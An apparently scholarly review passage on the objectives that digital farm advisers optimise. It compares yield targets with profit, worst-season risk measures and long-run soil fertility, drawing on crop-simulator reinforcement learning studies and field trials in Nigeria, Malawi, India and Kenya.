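A yield target does not account for prices, so its recommendation stays the same when fertiliser becomes expensive, even though farmers buy less. *Fertilizer demand and profitability amid global fuel-food-fertilizer crisis* (Assefa, Berhane and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in Ethiopia, a 1 percent rise in the fertiliser price reduces demand by 0.4 to 1.1 percent, depending on the crop. The share of farmers for whom fertiliser was profitable fell after the price surge. An adviser that kept recommending the old rate during those years would have treated farmers' sensible cutbacks as failures to follow advice.

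Long-running experiments show most clearly how much prices matter. *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice* (Wang and Yang, 2026) used 892 wheat response curves from two English experiments. Between 2020 and 2023, the price of a kilogram of nitrogen in Britain rose from the value of 4.1 kg of wheat to that of 10.7 kg, and the most profitable nitrogen rate on the curves from the main site fell from 219 to 174 kg per hectare. The standard British advice stayed at 219 kg because it does not adjust for prices.

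They also found a fault in judging machine-learning tools by how accurately they predict yield, as developers usually do. The best nitrogen rate depends on the slope of the response curve, which shows how much yield the next kilogram will add. In one illustration, a model whose yield predictions were all too high or all too low by 1.5 tonnes per hectare, but which had the right slope, would recommend exactly the right rate. Another model was off by only 0.24 tonnes but had the wrong slope, and recommended 50 kg too much. Across six trained models, accuracy at predicting yield was almost unrelated to the profitability of the advice (rank correlation 0.09).

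At normal prices, all six models gave less profitable advice than the standard guide. Following the best of the simpler models lost a median of 70 kg of grain per hectare compared with the ideal nitrogen rate, double the 35 kg lost by following the guide. Its recommendations exceeded the ideal rate by an average of 25 kg of nitrogen. Better models and extra data did not reliably help. Adjusting the recommendations afterwards, mainly by moving each one towards the average for similar fields, cut the median loss by 24 percent at the main site and by 43 percent at a second site whose data was not used in the design. The planned significance tests did not confirm the gain at the main site.

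These experiments used British wheat plots with far higher yields than most smallholders get, so the amounts do not apply to African maize. The point about slope still applies, because it follows from the definition of the economic optimum. Wang and Yang also show that small errors in the rate matter little, because profit changes slowly near its peak. A rate 20 kg away from the best one typically reduced profit by the value of only 23 kg of grain. In the worked example, the same error reduces profit by the value of 20 kg of grain, while the 60 kg error that comes from maximising yield reduces it by the value of 180 kg. Choosing the right target can therefore raise profit more than estimating the curve more precisely.

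*Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026) tested a related method outside simulations and historical data. The trial set the nitrogen rate where the predicted slope equals the price ratio and compared it with standard practice over three seasons. The mean difference in yield was not statistically significant. Yield alone does not show whether the method improved profit, because matching the usual yield with less nitrogen would still be more profitable.

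### Reward functions in crop simulators

Other systems learn a whole season's decisions instead of a single rate. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulated field, receives a score from a reward function, and gradually adopts the actions that score best. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Researchers can change one term in the reward function, retrain the program, and see how results on the simulated farm change.

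Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested different rewards for maize in Florida and in Zaragoza, Spain, in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Their program could apply nitrogen and water every day in the crop simulator DSSAT. The basic reward was the value of the harvest minus the cost of nitrogen and water, with nitrogen at five times the price of maize. Three other versions made water free, made nitrogen free or doubled the nitrogen price, and a fifth penalised nitrogen leaching from the soil. The table compares the Florida results for the four versions based on profit alone with those from following a local production guide.

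| Reward used in training | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit at the original prices ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 200 | 120 | 10,852 | 1,425 |
| Profit with free water | 200 | 732 | 11,244 | 813 |
| Profit with free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 10,865 | about −14,000 |
| Profit with nitrogen at double price | 160 | 102 | 10,358 | 1,398 |
| None (production guide) | 360 | 394 | 10,772 | 984 |

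With free nitrogen, the policy applied about 100 times as much nitrogen as the ordinary profit policy and harvested 13 kg more maize. The extra nitrogen barely raised yield, but the reward function included no cost to limit its use. This illustrates the result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimisation pushes whatever a target omits to an extreme. The example is artificial because no farmer could buy or would spread 20 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare. The policy with free water is a more realistic warning. It had the highest yield in the table but earned less than the production guide once water had its normal price.

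The Spanish results show how choosing a system by yield can lead to the wrong choice. The policy trained on profit yielded 10,477 kg per hectare, about 5 percent less than a baseline drawn from surveys of local farmers, but it earned $1,103 compared with $712 for the baseline. It also used less than half as much water.

Both cases simulated a single year's weather, 1982 in Florida and 1995 in Spain, so the reward did not average over good and bad seasons. The policies also depended on accurate measurements. When Tao and colleagues added errors of up to 2 °C to the temperature readings, a version of the Florida policy designed for real farms lost 13.9 percent of its profit.

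Later work has made reward functions more realistic in some respects. In *To Measure or Not*, Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025) deducted the equivalent of some wheat from their program's reward for each trip to the field to apply nitrogen and for each measurement it requested, from 5 kg for soil moisture to 25 kg for crop biomass. They also capped nitrogen at 200 kg per hectare to match Dutch regulations. On a smallholding, similar deductions could represent the family's labour, but the study covered only simulated Dutch wheat.

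Limits are harder to enforce when they are only penalties in the score. In *WOFOSTGym*, Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) rewarded yield and imposed a large penalty for exceeding 80 kg of fertiliser or 40 cm of water. Standard learning methods still sometimes exceeded the limits. A simple schedule that stopped at the limits never did, although its average reward was lower. If a limit represents all the cash a family has, software that can only recommend affordable amounts is safer than software trained with a penalty, which may still exceed the limit.

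The newest systems can take the target as an instruction. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to manage simulated crops, with the objective written into its prompt. A conventional neural network in the same framework has no such input, so it keeps optimizing for the reward it was trained on. After training on yield alone, the language model beat its untrained version when the prompt specified profit, careful water use or careful nutrient use, provided it reasoned before acting. Training on yield, profit and water together improved its scores on the three goals other than yield by about 0.6 on average, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and a standard set of agronomic rules scores 1. The scores were between 3.9 and 6.2.

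This makes a wrong target easier to correct, because an operator can rewrite a sentence instead of retraining the system. Someone still has to specify the right objective, and none of the four tested mentioned bad seasons or a family's budget. Profit was also harder to learn from than yield. Without a reasoning step, training often stalled at policies that applied almost nothing, since inputs cost money immediately and pay off only if the rest of the season goes well. Tao and colleagues had seen the same thing when they gave their program only the information a farmer could obtain. Such a policy is a training failure, though it may look cautious, and is not evidence for or against profit as the target. Gui and colleagues warn against using their policies on farms without local agronomic review and field validation.

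### Aiming at the worst seasons

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) brings bad seasons into the target without requiring a utility function. At level α, it is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of seasons:

CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ q_α ]

X is the outcome, such as yield or profit, and q_α is the value it falls below in a fraction α of seasons. CVaR is the average outcome in the worst fifth of seasons when α is 20 percent, and the ordinary average when α is 100 percent.

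*Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2021) compares four planting dates for rain-fed maize on poor, shallow, sandy soil, using a million simulations for each date. Planting on day 87 of the year gave the highest average yield, 3,629 kg per hectare, just ahead of 3,586 kg for day 102. In the worst fifth of seasons, day 87 averaged 1,059 kg and day 102 averaged 1,515 kg. Waiting 15 days lowers the average yield by 43 kg per hectare but adds 456 kg in the worst seasons, when the family is most likely to be short of food.

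Day 102 also came out ahead at the 5 and 80 percent levels. Baudry and colleagues suggest 20 percent or less for a household concerned about its food supply and about 80 percent for one that grows for the market. Both households would get the same advice here, so an adviser could recommend the later date without knowing much about the farmer's attitude to risk.

Fertiliser advice is more sensitive to the level chosen. In the worked example, where one season in four fails, maximising average profit across all seasons gives a rate of 120 kg, while maximising it across the worst half gives 80 kg. In the worst quarter of seasons, the crop never responds to fertiliser, so the best rate is zero. A developer who picks a low level because it sounds safe could talk poor families out of an investment that would pay in three seasons out of four. The level needs to come from the household, or at least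 from evidence about households like it.

Farmers do not have a million simulated seasons to learn from, but a bandit algorithm can learn while people act on its advice. It favours options that have done well and occasionally tries others in case they are better. Baudry and colleagues' version randomly reweights the past results for each option, calculates the CVaR of each reweighted record, and recommends the option with the highest CVaR. The calculated CVaR varies widely for options with few results, so they still get chosen from time to time.

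In *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers* (2022), Gautron, Baudry and colleagues tested this approach on 500 virtual maize farmers in southern Mali. Each year, between 250 and 350 of them volunteered to follow one of ten fertiliser practices. The target was the average of the worst 30 percent of outcomes, with each outcome measured as the extra grain from fertiliser minus 15 kg for every kilogram of nitrogen. This measure has the same form as profit in the worked example, but with 15 in place of the price ratio of 6, so nitrogen must add more grain to break even.

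The study kept the CVaR level at 30 percent, so its results show how the best practice varied with soil. About 70 kg of nitrogen was best on five of the seven soil types, which cover roughly two-thirds of farmers, and about 120 kg was best on the other two. The highest rate on offer, 180 kg, was not best on any soil. After four years, farmers following the bandit averaged 318 kg per hectare on this measure in their worst 30 percent of outcomes. The figure was 168 kg for farmers in a conventional trial that tested all ten practices equally for three years before choosing one, and 74 kg when the testing lasted five years. The algorithm also protected individuals by offering the most promising practices first to the farmers with the worst results so far.

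The simulation probably makes learning look faster than it would be in Mali. It drew separate weather for each recommendation, so a single year gave the algorithm data from many different seasons. In reality, 300 farmers in one district share the same year's rain or drought. The algorithm would need many years to collect data on enough bad seasons to estimate the average outcome in them, and during that time it might favour a practice that had not yet been tested in a drought. The simulation also left out pests, diseases and weeds.

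Newer methods are designed to get more from limited data. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) builds the curved response to inputs into the bandit, so that a result at one fertiliser rate also helps estimate the response at nearby rates. *Robust Crop Planning under Uncertainty* (2025) addresses the shortage of data on bad seasons by considering a range of possible probabilities and maximising expected revenue under the worst of them. If the farmer in the worked example knew only that the crop fails between one season in four and one in two, the same approach applied to profit would assume one in two and recommend 80 kg.

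## What field trials of digital advice found when they measured more than yield

The comparisons of yield and profit so far rest mostly on response curves and simulated farms, where farmers always apply the recommended fertiliser. Several randomised trials have recorded what real farmers did with digital advice and how it changed their costs and harvests.

If the crop price stays the same, advice can raise a farmer's harvest but lower profit, or the reverse, only if it also changes costs. Each trial's figures on fertiliser use and spending therefore matter as much as its figures on yield.

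### Rice in Kano: more grain from the same fertiliser

RiceAdvice is a phone app that extension agents use to work out which fertilisers a rice grower should apply to a field, how much and when. AfricaRice, the research centre that developed it, assessed it in 2016 and 2017 with 700 households in 35 villages of Kano state, Nigeria. Agents gave blanket advice in 17 control villages and personalised advice in the other 18, where some households also received the recommended fertiliser free.

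*One Size Fits All?* (2021) reports that rice-growing households that received only the personalised advice raised their yield by 7 percent and their profit by 10 percent. On average, they used no more fertiliser than the control group. *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* (Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues, 2023) notes that these households changed the type of fertiliser they applied rather than the total amount.

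Profit rose by a larger percentage than yield because profit is smaller than revenue, so the same gain in money is a larger share of profit. If revenue is about 1.4 times profit and costs do not change, a 7 percent rise in yield becomes a 10 percent rise in profit. Arouna found a similar pattern among 1,229 rice farmers in the Senegal River Valley, where adopting the app raised yield by 4 percent and profit by 6 percent. This is weaker evidence because the study was not randomised and relies on a statistical correction for differences between adopters and non-adopters.

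In Kano, a developer would have reached the same verdict on the app whether they looked at yield or profit, but conditions there were favourable. The growers had irrigation, which removes much of the risk from rain, and they already applied about 370 kg of fertiliser per hectare, so they could gain by using it better without buying more.

### Maize in northern Nigeria: advice with and without the spread of returns

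Maertens and colleagues studied rain-fed maize, where both the harvest and its price are less certain. As described earlier, farmers in this study spent significantly more on fertiliser only if they also learned how much returns vary. The trial followed 792 households in 99 villages from 2016 to 2018, with 33 villages in each of three groups.

Extension agents used Nutrient Expert to calculate the nutrients each field needed to reach a target yield. They also told farmers what return to expect at the current maize price. In one group of villages, they also gave farmers the expected returns at low, medium and high prices, taken from nine years of market records for the months after harvest. Control farmers received the blanket recommendation of 120 kg of nitrogen per hectare.

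The table shows the difference from the control group after two years. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Outcome (control average before the trial) | Advice alone | Advice plus the spread of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers using at least three of four recommended practices (29%) | +22 points | +34 points |
| Nitrogen applied (64 kg/ha) | +1* | +11 |
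| Maize yield (2,127 kg/ha) | +173 | +380 |
| Net revenue (148,000 naira/ha) | +6,000* | +20,500 |
| Maize per kg of nutrients (34 kg) | +0.3* | −0.4* |
| Greenhouse gas emissions per hectare (824 kg) | +19* | +148 |
| Emissions per tonne of maize (473 kg) | −25* | −20* |

Advice alone raised yields by 8 percent, although that result weakened when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The effect on net revenue is unclear, with an estimated gain of 4 percent and a margin of error from a 3 percent loss to an 11 percent gain. Farmers in this group used almost no extra fertiliser, so by the arithmetic that applied in Kano, their net revenue should have risen by more than 8 percent. Other costs may have absorbed part of the gain, or the difference may be due to chance.

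When the agents described the spread of returns, including the bad outcomes, as well as the average, farmers saw clear gains of 18 percent in yield and 14 percent in net revenue. The extra information did not reduce the risk itself, but Maertens and colleagues suggest that it kept farmers from expecting too much and giving up after one disappointing season. Another explanation, given in VoxDev, is that admitting the uncertainty may have made the advice more credible. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

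The revenue gains were also concentrated among farms with lower revenue. When farms at the same revenue rank in each group are compared, net revenue was about 31,000 naira higher at the tenth percentile and 24,000 higher at the median, with no clear difference among the top quarter. This is encouraging for household welfare, although a farm with low maize revenue does not always belong to a poor family.

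It would have been misleading to judge the tool by how closely farmers followed the recommended rate. The tool recommended an average of 135 kg of nitrogen per hectare to farmers who saw the spread of returns. They increased their use by only 11 kg and remained far below that rate, yet they earned more. Maertens and colleagues think most of the benefit came from better practices, such as splitting the fertiliser into several applications and placing it close to the plant. That advice is the same for every field. They estimate that building a site-specific tool for a new region costs at least $1 million, so they suggest that simpler advice on good practice might be more cost-effective in places like northern Nigeria.

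Some of those practices take more work, such as placing fertiliser in holes by hand, which the poorer group of farmers disliked in the earlier choice experiment. The trial's outcomes did not include hours worked, so the gain in revenue may overstate the gain in welfare.

Emissions per hectare rose by 18 percent among farmers who saw the spread of returns, but average emissions per tonne of maize did not clearly change. The researchers calculated emissions from fertiliser use with standard factors rather than measuring gases in the field, so more fertiliser automatically meant higher emissions per hectare. According to the paper's summary, the advice improved low nutrient efficiency and reduced high emission intensity, but this holds only for parts of the distribution. Farms that had been getting the most maize from each kilogram of nutrients became less efficient, as usually happens when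 farmers who use little fertiliser start using more.

### Soil tests and vouchers in Malawi

If farmers lack the money to act on advice, a voucher should make the advice more effective. Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations*, tested this idea with 2,034 households in 113 villages of central Malawi. Agents took soil from a plot each farmer chose. Before planting in late 2024, farmers in 40 villages received a soil report with fertiliser recommendations. Farmers in another 39 villages received the report and a voucher for 170,000 kwacha, about $100, to spend on any fertiliser at a named shop. The control group received their reports after the harvest.

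The report compared the farmer's expected yield with a higher target yield and listed the products and amounts for that soil. The voucher was worth as much as the government's subsidy on its standard package of one 50 kg bag each of urea and a blended fertiliser.

Advice alone had no detectable effect on fertiliser use, harvest or profit. Of these farmers, 97 percent remembered receiving the recommendation and most found it easy to understand, so delivery was not the problem. The advice changed the maize harvest by an estimated −12 kg, against an average of 779 kg, with a margin of error from −145 to +122 kg. A gain of more than about 16 percent is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a smaller one.

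Nearly all the farmers with vouchers used them, and their fertiliser use on the tested plot rose by about 30 kg. They bought urea and the standard blend in equal amounts, as in the subsidy package, regardless of their soil test recommendations. Those recommendations included potassium products for most plots, but voucher farmers applied almost none. They also applied no lime, even where the soil report recommended it.

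Ninety-three percent of voucher farmers who had received a recommendation said they had followed it, but fewer than 2 percent had applied exactly the recommended set of products. Judging the service only by whether users said they took its advice would have made it look highly successful.

The paper gives two figures for the voucher's effect on maize, roughly one-third and about 19 percent. The 19 percent is the increase in the total harvest from the tested plot, which rose by 151 kg. The one-third is an increase per acre and probably comes from an appendix estimate of 34 percent, while the main per-acre estimate is 44 percent. Plots in the voucher group were smaller on average, so the same harvest means a higher yield per acre. The per-acre estimates also use logarithms, which give a doubled harvest the same weight on a poor plot as on a good one. The total is the better figure for judging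 whether the voucher was worth its cost, because each household received one voucher regardless of plot size.

### Who gained, and at what maize price

The 151 kg of extra maize can look like a good or poor return, depending on whose costs and benefits are counted. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the paper's figures, which imply that 30 kg of fertiliser costs about 68,000 kwacha.

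| Account | Benefit (kwacha) | Cost (kwacha) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming household | 96,000 of extra maize and 94,000 less spent on inputs | None | +190,000 |
| Voucher programme, maize at 750 per kg | 113,000 of extra maize | 170,000 for the voucher | −57,000 |
| Voucher programme, maize at 1,360 per kg | 205,000 of extra maize | 170,000 for the voucher | +35,000 |
| Country as a whole, maize at 750 per kg | 113,000 of extra maize | 68,000 for the extra fertiliser | +45,000 |

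The household's profit rose by about half, and roughly half of that gain was money it no longer had to spend. The voucher could buy about 75 kg of fertiliser, but use rose by only 30 kg because much of the rest replaced fertiliser that farmers would have bought anyway. (The household row values the extra maize slightly lower because it comes from a separate estimate.)

The programme paid for some fertiliser that farmers would otherwise have bought themselves, and this spending added nothing to the harvest. Assefa and colleagues therefore conclude that the voucher fails a simple cost-benefit test at the farmgate price of 750 kwacha, the median price farmers received for their maize. For the country as a whole, however, the money farmers saved is a transfer from the programme to households. The cost to the country is the extra fertiliser, and the extra maize was worth more. This calculation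 leaves out soil tests, administration and family labour, any of which could reduce the net benefit.

The choice of maize price matters because many Malawian households buy maize for part of the year. A family that would otherwise have bought 151 kg saves the shop price, which reached 1,360 kwacha per kg in the months after the 2025 harvest, above the 1,126 kwacha at which the voucher breaks even. Using the shop price is reasonable only if the family can store its maize until prices rise, because a family that has to sell at harvest gets the farmgate price.

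The right price for maize depends on what the household would do with one more bag of it. An adviser that uses a single maize price in its objective will therefore undervalue fertiliser for families that buy maize, or overvalue it for families that sell.

Even the programme's loss at the farmgate price is uncertain. Covering the voucher at that price would take 227 kg of extra maize, which is within the margin of error around the estimate of 151 kg (about 10 to 292 kg).

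None of these accounts includes the soil. In the control group, 26 percent of households used dairy or poultry manure. The share was 10 percentage points lower in the voucher group, probably because manure takes work to collect and spread. A single season's profit does not reflect any loss to the soil from using less manure.

### Why the Malawian farmers did not follow the soil tests

Money was part of the reason, since only 14 percent of farmers who used the voucher said it covered everything the report recommended. But that does not explain why they spent the voucher on the usual products. Assefa and colleagues had no records of what the shops stocked, so they cannot tell whether potassium and lime were unavailable or farmers distrusted them.

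Calcium ammonium nitrate supplies nitrogen, as urea does, and farmers could afford it with the voucher. Yet among farmers whose report recommended it, about a tenth of those with a voucher applied it, compared with a quarter of those without one. Either the shops stocked it and farmers with vouchers chose the product they knew, or the shops did not have it.

Elsewhere, advice combined with money has changed what farmers buy. In a Tanzanian trial that Assefa and colleagues discuss, 4 percent of farmers who received only a voucher used ammonium sulphate, compared with 50 percent of those who also received a recommendation. Most plots there lacked sulphur, so the advice could focus on one missing nutrient, whereas farmers in Malawi often needed several unfamiliar products at once to follow their reports.

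The objective also contributed to the problem. A recommendation built around a target yield lists the full package of products but not which to buy first. Assefa and colleagues propose ranking the products by how much each would add, so that farmers who can afford only some of them know where to start, and suggest testing such rankings in a trial. This is the same change as asking the calculator in the earlier example for the best use of $30.

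### Voice messages in Odisha

Other services send regular advice on the whole season instead of calculating a fertiliser rate. Ama Krushi is a free service in the Indian state of Odisha that phones farmers with recorded messages each week and lets them record questions for agronomists. Its staff match the messages to the weather, for example by telling farmers to delay sowing until enough rain has fallen. It has no formula to maximise, so the agronomists set its objective through what they choose to recommend.

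Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (*The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, 2025) randomly offered the Ama Krushi extension service to half of 13,675 rice farmers. They surveyed the 5,204 farmers who joined first about the 2021 and 2022 seasons and used satellite images to estimate yields for the whole sample. Two of the four authors worked for Precision Development, the non-profit that built the service, and a third sits on its board.

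Across both seasons, farmers offered the service reported a 1.7 percent higher yield and a 4.1 percent larger harvest. The evidence for the harvest gain is stronger. Harvest can rise by more than yield because farmers may also plant more land. Among farmers whose yields were low before the trial, the larger planted area accounts for about 60 percent of the first-year harvest gain. A developer who tracked only yield would miss that part of the gain, although the extra land also requires more seed and work.

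The researchers could not establish the effect on profit. They had cost data for 1,929 farmers in the first season. The estimated gain was 4 percent, with a margin of error from a 19 percent loss to a 28 percent gain. Measuring profit precisely would have required a survey sample about ten times as large. This is a practical reason why so many evaluations measure only yield, even when the evaluators agree that profit matters more.

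The effect on crop losses was clearer. In 2022, the service reduced the share of farmers who lost more than half their rice by 2 percentage points, or about a tenth of the control group's 21 percent. It also reduced severe losses from pests and disease, and from bad weather other than floods, by about a quarter each.

The benefits were largest where the weather had been bad. The service raised harvests by 9 percent in areas that had more than 250 mm of rain in two days in 2021, and by close to zero elsewhere. In areas short of rain in 2022, it cut the share of farmers with severe losses from 28 to 22 percent. It did not help farmers hit by a sudden river flood that year. In the control group, 45 percent of these farmers lost more than half their crop. The service had no advance warning of the flood, and there may have been little useful advice to give.

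These regional comparisons are less certain than the averages. The researchers identified the weather shocks after they happened and had not designed the trial to compare areas. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the harvest result in the wet areas and the crop-loss result in the dry areas each had about a 7 percent probability of arising by chance if the service had no effect.

If the pattern is real, average yield understates what the service is worth. Suppose a household lives entirely on its rice and harvests 2,500 kg in a normal season and 1,000 kg after a severe loss. Reducing the chance of a severe loss from 28 to 22 percent raises its average harvest by 90 kg. With logarithmic utility, its certainty equivalent rises by about 109 kg, because the extra rice comes in the seasons when the household has least.

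### What the satellites could and could not see

Self-reported harvests may be biased if farmers want to please the people who gave them a free service. Satellite estimates avoid that problem. Cole and colleagues trained a model on 1,247 measurements of rice cut from sample plots, then used it to predict the yield of each farmer's main rice plot from its greenness in satellite images over the season.

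In 2021, satellite-predicted yield on the surveyed farmers' main plots rose by 0.9 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for yield based on the harvest and area that farmers reported. In 2022, the satellite data showed no gain across the full sample, while the survey still showed a small one.

Cole and colleagues suspect that the plot boundaries had gone out of date. They had mapped the plots only once, before the first season, and farmers later planted different parts of them. When the researchers divided the reported harvest by the originally mapped area, the survey gain in 2022 disappeared too. That fits their explanation, but the estimate has a margin of error of more than 200 kg per hectare either way, so it also fits several other explanations.

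The model's predictions also varied less than real yields, which tends to shrink any measured effect. Its training data included few plots that had lost their crop, so it was least reliable for crop loss, the outcome on which the service seems to have helped most. A manager who relied on satellite yield might have closed Ama Krushi after 2022, which the evidence would not have justified.

The satellite data were more useful for checking the survey. About a fifth of farmers missed each round of interviews, which could have distorted the results if those who took part differed between the two groups. Predicted yields showed little sign of such a difference.

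Because a phone message costs little, small benefits can justify the service. Ama Krushi cost $0.37 per farmer per year when the state took it over, and Cole and colleagues estimate that its long-run benefits are about ten times its costs. The calculation relies on a profit gain of roughly $30 per farmer in areas with excess rain. Such rain affects about 6 percent of farmers in a typical year, so the gain averages $1.80 across all farmers. But the $30 comes from a single season and is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ratio of ten is much less certain than the cost.

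### Text messages in Kenya and Rwanda

Six trials in Kenya and Rwanda tested an even simpler service, text messages encouraging farmers to use lime and fertiliser. Cole and colleagues found increases of a few percentage points in several practices in their own study, which they describe as consistent with a joint analysis of the six trials. The programmes reached several hundred thousand farmers, so even a small change could affect thousands of farms.

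The analysis concerns whether farmers used the recommended inputs, so it is evidence of influence, not profit. The difference matters for lime, which reduces soil acidity and helps little on soil that isn't acidic. If a manager kept whichever message led to the most lime purchases, a purchase by a farmer who didn't need lime would count as much as one by a farmer who did.

### Where the target was at fault and where it was not

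Yield and profit clearly rose together in Kano and among the Nigerian maize farmers who were shown the spread of returns. The maize farmers' revenue rose by a smaller percentage than their yield, as expected when fertiliser use also rises. For maize farmers who received advice alone, the results look better by yield than by revenue, but the revenue estimate is too imprecise to show that the two diverged. They did diverge in Malawi, though only in the programme's account and at the farmgate price.

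Advice alone seems to have failed in Malawi mainly because farmers lacked money, could not get the products or were unfamiliar with them. Replacing the target yield with expected profit would not have made lime available or given farmers the cash to buy it. But it might have produced a shorter and cheaper list, so Assefa and colleagues' proposal to rank the products deserves a test. The failure in Odisha was different because the service had no warning of the flood, which neither a better target nor more money would have provided.

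None of these trials found that advice raised farmers' yields but clearly reduced their profits, which response curves imply would happen if farmers applied fertiliser past the economic optimum. One likely reason is that farmers held back. The Nigerian maize growers applied far less than the tool recommended, so the trial gives little evidence of how much money full compliance would have cost them. No trial compared villages given the yield-maximising rate with villages given the profit-maximising rate. Until one does, the loss from a yield target has to be estimated from response curves. That loss could grow if a programme gives away fertiliser or ties loans to the recommended rate, because farmers may then stop holding back.

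## Counting the soil over many seasons

The trials in Nigeria, Malawi and India measured harvests over a season or two, which is too short to show how the advice affected the land. A single season's yield or profit excludes the value of the land afterwards, the last term of the welfare benchmark, so an adviser can raise either measure by depleting the soil.

### How a field loses fertility

Soil is a stock, so its condition next season is its condition now, plus what the farmer and the crop add, minus what harvests, decay and rain remove.

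Organic carbon makes up about half of soil organic matter, the decayed plants and manure that hold water and nutrients. Microbes gradually break this matter down and release nitrogen, which feeds the crop. At Embu, one of four Kenyan sites in *Managing soil organic carbon in tropical agroecosystems* (Laub, Corbeels and colleagues, 2023), the topsoil held about ten times as much carbon as nitrogen. The decay of organic matter containing a tonne of carbon would therefore release roughly 100 kg of nitrogen. A farmer can harvest well for years on this nitrogen, and an adviser judged on yield would not count the organic matter lost to supply it.

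Harvests also remove nutrients. Maize stover (the stalks and leaves) in the same trials contained about 7 g of nitrogen and 9 g of potassium per kilogram. A family that takes 3 tonnes of it off a hectare for feed or fuel removes about 22 kg of nitrogen and 27 kg of potassium, in addition to the nutrients in the grain. A nitrogen shortage can show in the next crop, but the potassium loss may not show for many years if the soil has large reserves.

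Urea and ammonium fertilisers can slowly acidify the soil. Bacteria release acid when they turn ammonium into nitrate, and the acid stays behind if rain washes the nitrate away before the crop absorbs it. Yields may barely change at first, but below a pH of roughly 5.5, aluminium starts to dissolve and damage roots, and yields can then fall quickly unless the farmer applies lime. The four Kenyan sites started at a pH of 5.3 to 5.5, so they had little room for further acidification.

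Erosion is the hardest loss to notice. A millimetre of topsoil weighs about 13 tonnes per hectare, yet few farmers would see that it was gone. Yields may take decades to fall on deep soil, but they fall much sooner on thin soil over rock.

### Trading this season's harvest for later ones

Suppose practice A yields 3.0 tonnes of maize per hectare in the first season but wears out the soil, so its yield falls by 3 percent each season. Practice B costs the same and yields a steady 2.7 tonnes. B yields more than A from the fifth season, when A's yield has fallen to 2.66 tonnes, but B's total harvest doesn't overtake A's until the ninth. A trial that ended before the ninth season would therefore show a larger total harvest for A.

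Over longer periods, the choice depends on the discount rate r, which sets how much less a later harvest counts. A tonne of maize t seasons from now is worth 1 / (1 + r)ᵗ tonnes today. If both practices continue forever, their values in tonnes per hectare are:

A = 3.0(1 + r) / (r + 0.03)

B = 2.7(1 + r) / r

At a rate of 20 percent a season, B is worth 16.2 tonnes and A 15.7. At 30 percent, A is worth 11.8 tonnes and B 11.7. The two are equal at 27 percent. Where farmers plant twice a year, as at the Kenyan sites, 27 percent a season is equivalent to 61 percent a year.

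*Agricultural Productivity and Soil Carbon Dynamics* (Berazneva, Conrad and colleagues, 2019) estimates that discount rates of 5 to 25 percent partly explain how farmers in western Kenya manage their soil. B is the better practice throughout that range. Rates inferred from behaviour may also be too high, because a farmer who cannot borrow will look impatient even if she is not. *Soil Management for Smallholders* (Berazneva and Güereña, 2019) notes that smallholders still have little access to credit and that short-term needs often take priority over investment in the soil.

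The benchmark's utility function already gives an extra bag of maize more weight when the family has little, so assigning a poor family a higher discount rate because it needs food now would count the same hardship twice. A higher rate would also be wrong for a family that is poor every year. If such a family lived entirely on this maize and had logarithmic utility, the discount rate at which A becomes the better choice would rise from 27 to 29 percent, because A makes the family steadily poorer.

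A family that is unusually short of food this season has a stronger reason to choose A. B yields 300 kg less per hectare in the first season and about 670 kg less over the first four. A grant or an affordable loan could cover that shortfall, after which B yields more every season. Berazneva and Güereña similarly recommend subsidising the initial investment in soil and designing programmes that bring some benefit early.

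This assumes that the family keeps the land. If it has a probability q of losing the field after each season, it should multiply next season's harvest by (1 − q) / (1 + r) instead of 1 / (1 + r). At a discount rate of 10 percent a season, A becomes the better choice once the risk of losing the field exceeds about 13 percent. At 20 percent, a 6 percent risk is enough. A tenant with a three-season lease should choose A at any discount rate, since she won't benefit from the soil's condition after the lease ends.

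An adviser that serves this tenant cannot honestly recommend B, even though the next user of the field will be left with worse soil. A longer lease, or a payment for the soil's condition when the lease ends, would make B worth recommending. The adviser therefore needs to ask how long the farmer expects to keep the plot, because soil tests and satellite images cannot show this.

### What nineteen years of maize did to Kenyan soil

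Real soils do not decline at a fixed 3 percent a season, and few African experiments have lasted long enough to show how they change. Laub and colleagues analysed four that did, which began in 2002 or 2005 and used identical treatments. Researchers grew maize twice a year, with either 240 kg of mineral nitrogen per hectare a year or none. They combined each nitrogen rate with manure, prunings from the shrubs *Tithonia* or *Calliandra*, maize stover, sawdust, or no organic input. The organic inputs supplied either 1.2 or 4 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year.

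On plots without organic inputs, the carbon content of the topsoil fell by an average of 42 percent over 19 years. The higher rate of manure limited the loss to 13 percent, and the higher rate of either shrub limited it to about 24 percent. Neither mineral nitrogen alone nor sawdust significantly slowed the loss, and stover did not slow it significantly at three of the four sites. Carbon increased only at the site that started with the least, on plots that combined mineral nitrogen with the higher rate of manure or *Calliandra*.

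Laub and colleagues think carbon fell almost everywhere because farmers had converted the sites to cropland only a few decades earlier, so the soil was still losing carbon it had stored under natural vegetation. Every plot received phosphorus and potassium, so the trials probably understate carbon losses on farms that use no fertiliser.

The manure result is hard to turn into advice because adding four tonnes of carbon per hectare each year takes about 17 tonnes of dry manure. Laub and colleagues acknowledge that smallholders often cannot obtain the quantities needed to build carbon. A system designed only to maximise soil carbon would still recommend the manure to these farmers. Laub and colleagues suggest adding intercrops, rotations and crops with extensive roots.

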